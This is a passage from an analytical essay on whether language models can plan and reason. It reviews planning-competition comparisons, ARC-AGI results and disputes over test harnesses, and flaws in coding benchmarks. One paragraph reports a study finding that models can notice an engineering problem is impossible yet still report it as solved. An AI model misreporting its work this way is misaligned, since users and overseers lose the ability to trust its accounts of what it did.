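The largest change in the evidence came from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; May 2026 version), which compared language models with the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers took eight domains from the competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

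Each model got the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist for a correct answer. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Among the dedicated planning programs, Scorpion Maidu solved the most, 234, DecStar solved 227, and LAMA, which earlier comparisons had commonly used, solved 204. Language models reached this level only recently. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, while GPT-5 solved 205.

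| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rebuild stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors by elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
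| Rovers: collect samples and send data with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: gather spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The lead of 11 tasks is too small, and depends too much on the choice of domains, to show which planner is better. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks. But the totals do show that a general language model now performs at about the level of programs that specialists built for planning.

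The differences between domains are more informative than the totals. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, the pattern is to collect enough spanners on the way to the gate and then tighten the nuts. LAMA's longest plan there had only 21 steps, but a task can contain hundreds of spanners, and a program that searches may waste time on choices that make no difference. Rovers has no such simple pattern. Up to 29 vehicles must divide the sampling, photography and transmission between them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only half as many tasks there as Scorpion Maidu.

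Knowing a good method also explains some of the success in Blocksworld. In the text it wrote before its answers, Gemini often followed the simple method of putting every block on the table first. A short program written only for Blocksworld could do the same with any number of blocks. The classical planners in the comparison had no such program because they must work for any domain. Choosing a suitable method and applying it correctly to hundreds of blocks is still an achievement, but it differs from searching through possible plans.

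GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. By LeCun's formula, a plan of that length has an 18% chance of being flawless if the model makes an error once in a thousand steps and repairs none. One success among many attempts is not enough to determine the error rate, but several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, so errors must be rare at least in the domains that suit them.

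The planners ran on a single processor core and usually needed seconds for the tasks they could solve, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory just to run. For a task already written in PDDL, a planner is the better first choice.

### What changes when the names disappear

GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when they were obfuscated, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. In four of the eight domains, at least one model did better on the obfuscated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 30 solved tasks to 34 in Transport, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 31 to 41 in Spanner, the largest gain. Each model attempted each task only once, so the smaller gains may well be due to chance.

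*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the drops in performance under obfuscation as confirmation that progress in planning comes from world knowledge, not symbolic search. This explanation fits GPT-4.1, which lost all 20 of its successes, and partly fits GPT-5, but it does not fit a model that solves 231 tasks made of meaningless strings.

Such a model might still recognise a familiar task from its structure, even when strings replace the original names. For example, a task in which an agent pushes things onto marked squares in a grid is recognisable as Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues therefore read the text that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote while solving the obfuscated tasks. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport by name, but never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

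The model solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it identified (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it did not (134, down from 141). If recognition had kept its scores up, the second drop should have been larger. The equal drops are good evidence against simple recall, though not conclusive, because a model could use a resemblance without mentioning it.

Obfuscating the names also lengthens the reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found longer reasoning in a much smaller model, QwQ-32B, which typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve an obfuscated Blocksworld task, far more than for the ordinary version. Part of any drop in scores under obfuscation may therefore come from the token limit. A score alone does not distinguish a model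 that cannot plan without meaningful names from one that only plans less efficiently without them.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot solve formal planning tasks by themselves. The experiments also met most of the conditions for distinguishing a general procedure from retrieval, since the tasks were new, used meaningless names and reached sizes far beyond PlanBench's. But nobody outside the companies knows how large the planning tasks in the training data were, so it is unclear whether the test included larger tasks than the models had trained on.

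Newer models have appeared since, and results on similar puzzles suggest how quickly such findings become outdated. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they tried in each of three hard sets. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard puzzles of one of those three types, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, though not the same puzzles as in April. On very hard ordinary sudokus, many of the remaining failures were cases where the model gave no answer. Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50 puzzles.

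### Shortest plans, guarantees, numbers and time

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a bolder claim for their company's own model. They write in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that language models track the theoretical optimum in Blocksworld "with near-perfect precision".

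In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had to take one block from each of many towers and stack these goal blocks in a given order. Every block above a goal block has to move to the table, which takes two actions. Each goal block except the bottom one in the new stack then takes two actions to stack. If three goal blocks lie under four, two and three other blocks, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions. The simple rule "clear, then stack" always gives the shortest possible plan.

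Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of these tasks and a shortest plan for 21%. So only about a third of its valid plans were as short as possible, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect precision. When the team put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the simple rule was no longer enough, Gemini still found a valid plan for 58% of tasks, but a shortest plan for only 10%. The valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

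The comparison with classical software was also lopsided. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks, but Bohnet and colleagues gave it only 60 seconds, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The experiment shows that Gemini can solve very large Blocksworld tasks, sometimes with no wasted moves, but not that it can find shortest plans in general.

A correctly built classical planner never returns an invalid plan, and many planners will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model comes with neither guarantee. Checking its answers with a validator removes the invalid plans, which is enough if the user can try again. But the validator cannot find plans the model missed or show that a task has no solution.

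The eight competition domains also leave out continuous quantities and actions that take time. In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026), models had to pour and mix liquids until each vessel held the right amounts. On tasks with several goals, with one prompting method and three attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89.5%, GPT-5.4 77.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 38.2% and the older GPT-4o 17.1%. Recent models can evidently plan with quantities, though succeeding once in three attempts is easier than succeeding in the single attempt allowed in the competition tasks. These results don't show whether models can plan actions that take time. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) finds that when models only write the PDDL and other software does the planning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are weakest on PDDL 2.1, the version that adds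 numbers and time.

### Acting one step at a time

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (October 2026) reach a much more negative conclusion than Corrêa and colleagues. They wrote 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution, and described them to the models in ordinary English. A validator checked every action against a PDDL version of the task that the models never saw. The tasks covered three classic domains and two new ones, on hospital beds and computer servers.

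The team ran the tasks in two ways. Offline, a model read the description and returned a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. Online, it worked as an agent, with one set of tools for inspecting the situation and another for changing it. The team ended an attempt as soon as the model tried an action whose conditions were not met, reasoning that such an action might do harm in a hospital.

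The online version cannot be harder in principle, because an agent can read the description, work out the whole plan as it would offline, and then carry it out step by step. The team proved this formally and checked that the limit on tool calls was high enough for every successful offline plan. If an agent does worse online, the cause must therefore be the agent or its harness.

All four models did worse. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks offline (78%) and 16 online (40%). Across all models, the agents checked the current state just before only 7% of their actions. In more than half of the attempts with at least one action, they never checked it, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. About two thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

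More elaborate prompting and agent designs did not reliably help. The team compared six ways of prompting offline and three kinds of agent online, including one in which a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the agent took it. The reviewer had no better information than the agent, because it read the same history and could not inspect the state. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing first raised its offline score from 57.5% to 77.5%, but with only 40 tasks and many comparisons, even this gain could be luck. The most elaborate prompting method used 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and lowered the scores of three of the four models.

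The two studies mostly disagree because they tested different models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without reasoning training, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash families, because the prompting methods were designed for such models. They also capped offline answers at 4,096 tokens, about a sixteenth of what Gemini 3.1 Pro could use in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The studies agree where they overlap, since GPT-4.1, which also lacks reasoning training, solved only 20 of the 360 competition tasks. The 78% is higher because the tasks were much smaller, with shortest plans of at most 63 actions.

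So the October scores don't show how well current models write plans. They do concern whether a system that acts in a changing situation checks the state before it commits itself, which Corrêa and colleagues left out. Reasoning models show signs of related trouble. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) asked models to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually began with a sensible strategy, such as heading for a page with many links, but they went in circles in 66% and 61% of the games the researchers inspected. In those games, they nearly always noted in writing that they were repeating themselves, but did not change the plan. The game is harder to plan than a PDDL task, because a player does not know a page's links until it gets there.

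### Recognising that no plan exists

Every task in the competition set appears, from its design, to have a solution, so a model is not penalised for always returning a plan. In practice, some goals cannot be reached. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made tasks unsolvable with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. The models they tested recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those successes came from a single task. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model wrongly claimed only once that no plan existed.

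Reasoning training has reduced the weakness but not removed it. In 2024, o1-preview correctly identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, while earlier models identified roughly none, but it still wrote an impossible plan for 54%. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, o1-preview also began to call solvable tasks impossible, in 11.5% of cases.

*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) ran a similar test with pictures of mazes. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 classified 25 of 28 unsolvable mazes as solvable. With moderate reasoning, it misclassified six. The improvement makes sense, because a single route proves that a maze can be solved, but proving that it can't means ruling out every route.

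Training may also partly explain this weakness. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that models do not learn to detect unsolvable problems unless their training includes some. Reinforcement learning on problems that all have a checkable answer rewards a model for always giving an answer. If that is the cause, developers can correct the weakness with different training data, and the weakness is not strong evidence about whether the models can plan.

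A model that detects an impossible task also needs to report that it is impossible. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026) tested a range of models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that models can notice that a problem is impossible yet still report it as solved. A validator would catch this in a formal planning task, but most engineering problems do not have one.

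## Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A PDDL file states every condition and effect, so solving the task shows that a model can use rules but not that it can discover them. Some tests leave out the rules, so the model has to infer them from a few examples or by trying things.

A model could still pass such a test by recall if its training data contained the same rules. Test designers take four precautions against this:

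- They invent new rules for each item, so there is no stored solution to look up.
- They give only a few examples, because a program that sees thousands can learn a statistical pattern without finding the rule.
- They keep the scored items secret, so that developers cannot train on them.
- They try the items on untrained people. If nobody could solve an item, a model's failure would not show that it lacks an ordinary human ability.

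Chollet's ARC tests use all four. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how its designers checked that two items were different enough. They looked for a single program that solved both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the items had too much in common. They also excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on basic notions such as objects, shapes and gravity.

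### A puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The following puzzle is invented, but it requires the solver to work out what some symbols mean, a difficulty typical of the test.

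1. Each first grid has three small coloured shapes along the top, with no hole, one hole and two holes. Below them are larger grey shapes.
2. In the second grid, the grey shapes have changed colour. In the first example, those with one hole turned red, which suggests that one hole means red.
3. In the second example, the shapes with one hole turned green, so that guess was wrong. But the small one-hole shape at the top is also green in this example, and it was red in the first.
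4. The rule is therefore that each grey shape takes the colour of the small shape with the same number of holes. The solver applies it to a new grid, in which the small shapes have colours that none of the examples used.

All the evidence is visible from the start, and the only thing to do is answer. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. One game, called tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and a player has to do roughly this:

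1. Try the controls and compare the picture before and after, to find out what they move and where the walls are.
2. Discover what ends a level.
3. Discover what happens on meeting a guard.
4. Work out how the patrols move, then plan a route that allows for where they will be several turns later.

The player therefore has to choose which evidence to collect, and every action used to collect it counts towards the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, played tu93 in a version of the test that let it write and run code. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

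LeCun argues that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Astra evidently could in tu93, at least with a tool for running code. But the games have fixed rules and no element of chance, and nothing moves between turns, so this is weak evidence that a model could do the same in a kitchen or on a building site.

### How to read a score

A model's score on each level it completes in ARC-AGI-3 is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number taken by people who completed that level. A model that takes twice the median scores 25%, and one that takes ten times the median scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for taking fewer actions than the median. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

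Models can get the same score by performing very differently. A model that completes every level but takes 1.8 times as many actions as people scores about 30%. A model that plays as efficiently as people but gets stuck after the second level in half the games and after the third in the other half also scores 30%.

The squared formula penalises blind search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game in the 2025 preview of the test. The preview contest's winner was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%, largely by searching for winning combinations. In the released version, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of actions people took on that level.

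Humans can solve 100% of the games, as the foundation states, in the sense that some untrained people can solve each one. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. A typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI, which had an interest in a low figure, estimated from the records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

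### The scores

On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The best model at its release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's April recalculation. A model could get that score by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and completing nothing else. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

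Other companies followed within weeks. These are some of the entries for October and November 2026 in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
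| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

A model can thus solve four-fifths of the puzzles and almost none of the games. Some of this gap may come from the harness, since Astra got above 90% only with its provider's memory features, and the smaller models may have run without similar features. But the harness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A model that is good at finding a rule in evidence laid out for it evidently may still do badly when it must find the evidence itself.

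### Model or harness?

The dispute about harnesses began before Astra. In its paper, the foundation said it would not use special harnesses for official scores, because those scores would reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harnesses. In the paper's example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Duke team had developed the harness on a few public games, and what the team built into it did not help on every other game.

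OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), which explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The model reasons privately before each action, and the official harness deleted this reasoning after the action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

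ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison between companies fair. ARC Prize later began reporting results both with and without such settings. Its account of Astra says that the standard harness shows how models compare when each must choose what to write down, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, shows how a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

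Astra's results show how much depends on memory:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That explanation would support OpenAI's diagnosis, but nobody seems to have tested it.

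TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW concludes that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also reports that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so customers can assemble the same system.

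Whether a harness gives the model knowledge about the games matters more than who built it. The Duke harness supplied a strategy that people had worked out on some of the games, whereas the adapter supplies only the model's own earlier thoughts. People in the foundation's tests could remember their thoughts from a minute before, so a model that loses its own is at a disadvantage that has little to do with reasoning. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of how well Astra can learn these games, and the 62.7% score is the better basis for comparing it with models from other companies. The 62.7% score also shows a real weakness, because Astra could leave itself notes and they were often not good enough.

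### Had the models practised?

Keeping test items secret does not stop a developer from training on similar ones. A model can invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful attempts. After millions of these, a new puzzle may differ little from one the model has already practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. In one check, Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

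That proves the model had seen ARC material, but not that it had memorised the answers. Specialised practice can still raise scores without producing general intelligence. A model with only 4 billion weights won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24%. Its makers at Nvidia trained it on synthetic puzzles beforehand and continued training it during the test.

ARC Prize published 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, kept 110 hidden, and designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games and requires their providers not to retain the data. It also monitors the gap between public and hidden scores for signs of a leak. The gap is hard to interpret because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which games are harder. In its April paper, it described the hidden games as significantly more difficult, but in its current testing policy it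 describes the public games as harder.

These precautions make it unlikely that Astra had seen the hidden games. They don't rule out that it practised on thousands of similar ones, since Astra came out almost six months after the test. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient. But the count includes only actions taken during the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence would also take into account everything the model learned in training, including any practice on similar games.

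It also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved. The difference would matter to a buyer, though it is weak evidence about intelligence.

### A profile of human abilities

ARC carefully measures a narrow range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a broad range with a ten-part profile that compares a model with a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored zero out of 10 for storing new memories, 3 for speed, and 4 each for working memory, visual processing and retrieving stored knowledge. Within those categories, it also scored zero for avoiding invented facts and for visual reasoning, such as recognising a rotated shape.

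GPT-5 did fairly well at reasoning about new problems, scoring 7 points out of 10. It got full marks for planning, which is worth only one point, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. Psychologists test adaptation by having someone sort cards by an unstated rule, telling them only whether each choice was right. Players do something similar in ARC-AGI-3, so later models have probably closed some of this gap. But even full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%, so most of what it lacked on this scale is outside what ARC tests.

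Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using one strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is a long input that substitutes for lasting memory. The Provider Adapter does something similar. Its summaries let Astra use in level five what it learned in level one, but playing the game doesn't change the model's weights. A person who plays tu93 remembers it the next day without a summary. The definition doesn't specify whether such help is allowed. Aguilera Briones criticises it for a related gap: it doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

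The total depends heavily on the choice of weights, questions and graders. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need not be equal and that an average can hide a severe weakness, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. There is no fixed set of questions, and different graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models only up to GPT-5, and those scores cannot be assumed to hold for the later models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3.

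They also reject any definition of AGI by profit, because the iPhone has earned billions and nobody thinks it is intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered such a definition, which required an AI able to generate $100 billion.

### What does a defeated benchmark prove?

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize called the results a step change but declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking. To some, it looks as if critics of language models name a new test each time a model passes the last one.

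Optimists who count success on a benchmark as evidence of general ability must also count failure on the next one as evidence against it, and models have failed this way twice in the ARC series. Reasoning models had made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024, but a few months later the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. By early 2026 they were doing well on ARC-AGI-2, but they then scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Untrained people could pass both new tests. The *Nature* comment declaring that AGI had arrived appeared in February 2026, a month before the ARC-AGI-3 failure.

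The Duke result shows that the harness was to blame for the March failure on some games. The harness can't explain the failure on every game, because Opus 4.6 scored zero on one of them even with the Duke harness.

There is also a selection effect, because designers publish tests that current models fail, and companies then work on the tests that get attention. We would expect models to pass one test after another if they were becoming more general, but also if developers were fixing one weakness at a time. Scores from the day a test comes out distinguish these explanations better than scores from six months later.

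Sceptics argue that when a model passes a test, this shows only that the test did not measure general ability. That is reasonable when the test was flawed and the definition of general ability stays the same. ARC Prize, for example, had evidence that training had covered its earlier puzzles, and it changed the test but kept its definition of AGI, the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But if sceptics reject every test simply because a model passed it, no test result could count against their view.

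Both sides could say in advance which results would count against them. The optimistic argument would be weaker if the leading models, even with their own memory features, badly failed another new test on the day it was released, and untrained people could pass it. The sceptical argument would be weaker if models that were finished before a test existed matched people on it at the first attempt, without any help specific to that test. One such match might be due to luck or an unlucky choice of test. If it happened on several tests that their designers had tried to make difficult for models, sceptics would have to name an ability that most people have and the models still lack.

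No ARC-AGI-3 result meets the second condition, because the high scores all came from models released after the test. OpenAI gives an anecdote that comes closer, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the model could have read a great deal about the first game, and one win is not a controlled test.

ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. Most people would fail such tests. If the next version measures these abilities, a low score will no longer show that a model lacks an ability ordinary people have, and critics will be right to complain about moving goalposts.

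## Whether skill at programming carries over to other tasks

Astra learned the maze game tu93 largely by writing programs, which suggests that skill at programming can help a model with other tasks. Programming is also the strongest example in the commercial argument, and premise 4 of that argument is that the skill carries over. Whether it does depends partly on why models are so good at programming.

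### Why programming suits language models

Programmers publish an enormous amount of text. A public software project often contains the finished code, bug reports, the changes that fixed the bugs and the tests that confirmed the fixes, so training data from these projects includes problems alongside their solutions.

Programs are also easy to check, because a computer can run a project's tests and score the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the other fields where this works: mathematics, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. The list does not include law, management or nursing. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) describes attempts to extend automatic scoring to more fields by turning ordinary text into multiple-choice questions about a missing passage. A computer can grade those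 questions, but picking the missing sentence of a legal opinion is a very different task from advising a client.

Failure in programming usually does little harm, because a model can work on a copy of a project and the developer can replace the copy if the model ruins it. The model can therefore try many approaches, whereas a builder can't keep pouring the same foundation to see which way works. When firms use coding agents, a person usually chooses the goal and reviews the result, so the model seldom has to decide what is worth doing.

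### One coding task, from attempt to update

Developers train coding agents with the same kind of reinforcement learning they use for reasoning models, and a program scores each attempt. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a correct solution scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a finer score. They work at Surge AI, which built the 1,700 tasks they used to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model whose weights anyone can download. A task of their kind might go like this:

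1. The model gets a copy of a software project and a request for a change. Twelve hidden tests check the new behaviour, and 100 more check that everything that worked before still works.
2. The model makes several separate attempts (eight in the experiment, four in the table below). In each one it reads files, edits them, runs commands and decides when it has finished.
3. A program runs the tests. The reward is the share of the 12 new tests that pass, but it drops to zero if even one of the 100 old tests fails.
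4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the attempt's "advantage".
5. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A cap limits how far one update can push.

| Attempt | New tests passed | Old tests broken | Reward | Advantage |
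|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 12 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| B | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| C | 3 of 12 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| D | 12 of 12 | 1 | 0 | −1.34 |

Attempt D did everything the request asked but still came last because it broke something. No attempt succeeded completely, yet the model can learn from the differences between them. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four would have scored zero, leaving no differences to learn from. Such ties are common on hard tasks. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail or all succeed is 0.95^8 + 0.05^8, or 66%.

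The update covers only what the model wrote, not the tools' replies, such as error messages. The model therefore learns which commands tend to lead to success, but this stage gives it no direct practice in predicting what a command will do, which is the ability LeCun says it lacks. Each attempt also gets a single advantage, so the useless steps in a good attempt become more likely along with the useful ones. It takes many attempts to average this out. Mehta and colleagues ran 108 rounds of 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or about 13,800 attempts, to go through the training set once.

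### Do programming scores measure programming?

Both such training and the benchmarks that measure its results are only as good as their tests. For two years the best-known benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a bug report, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix.

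In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not mentioned. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

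The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that a good model had trouble with, but that is still 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, gave an earlier estimate of only 5% to 10% in *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark flawed. If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure progress.

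These flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes them look better. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a setting that was not in the description, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. Because one problem lowers the score and the other raises it, nobody can correct the score by adding or subtracting a few points.

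OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review followed by human checks marked 27.4% as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 34.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks were always impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so models must be passing some of them. Some tests are so lenient that they accept incomplete fixes, which was the fault the engineers found most often, in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also guess or remember unstated requirements.

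Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, may reject a change that passes all its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes (pull requests, or PRs) and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. Even with 68% counted as full marks, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

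Many rejections concerned style and project conventions, which a clearer prompt might fix. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or did not solve the reported problem. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises after criticism, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap still matters for transfer because a model that has learned to make tests pass has learned only part of programming, and most other jobs have no such tests.

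### Scores that rise together

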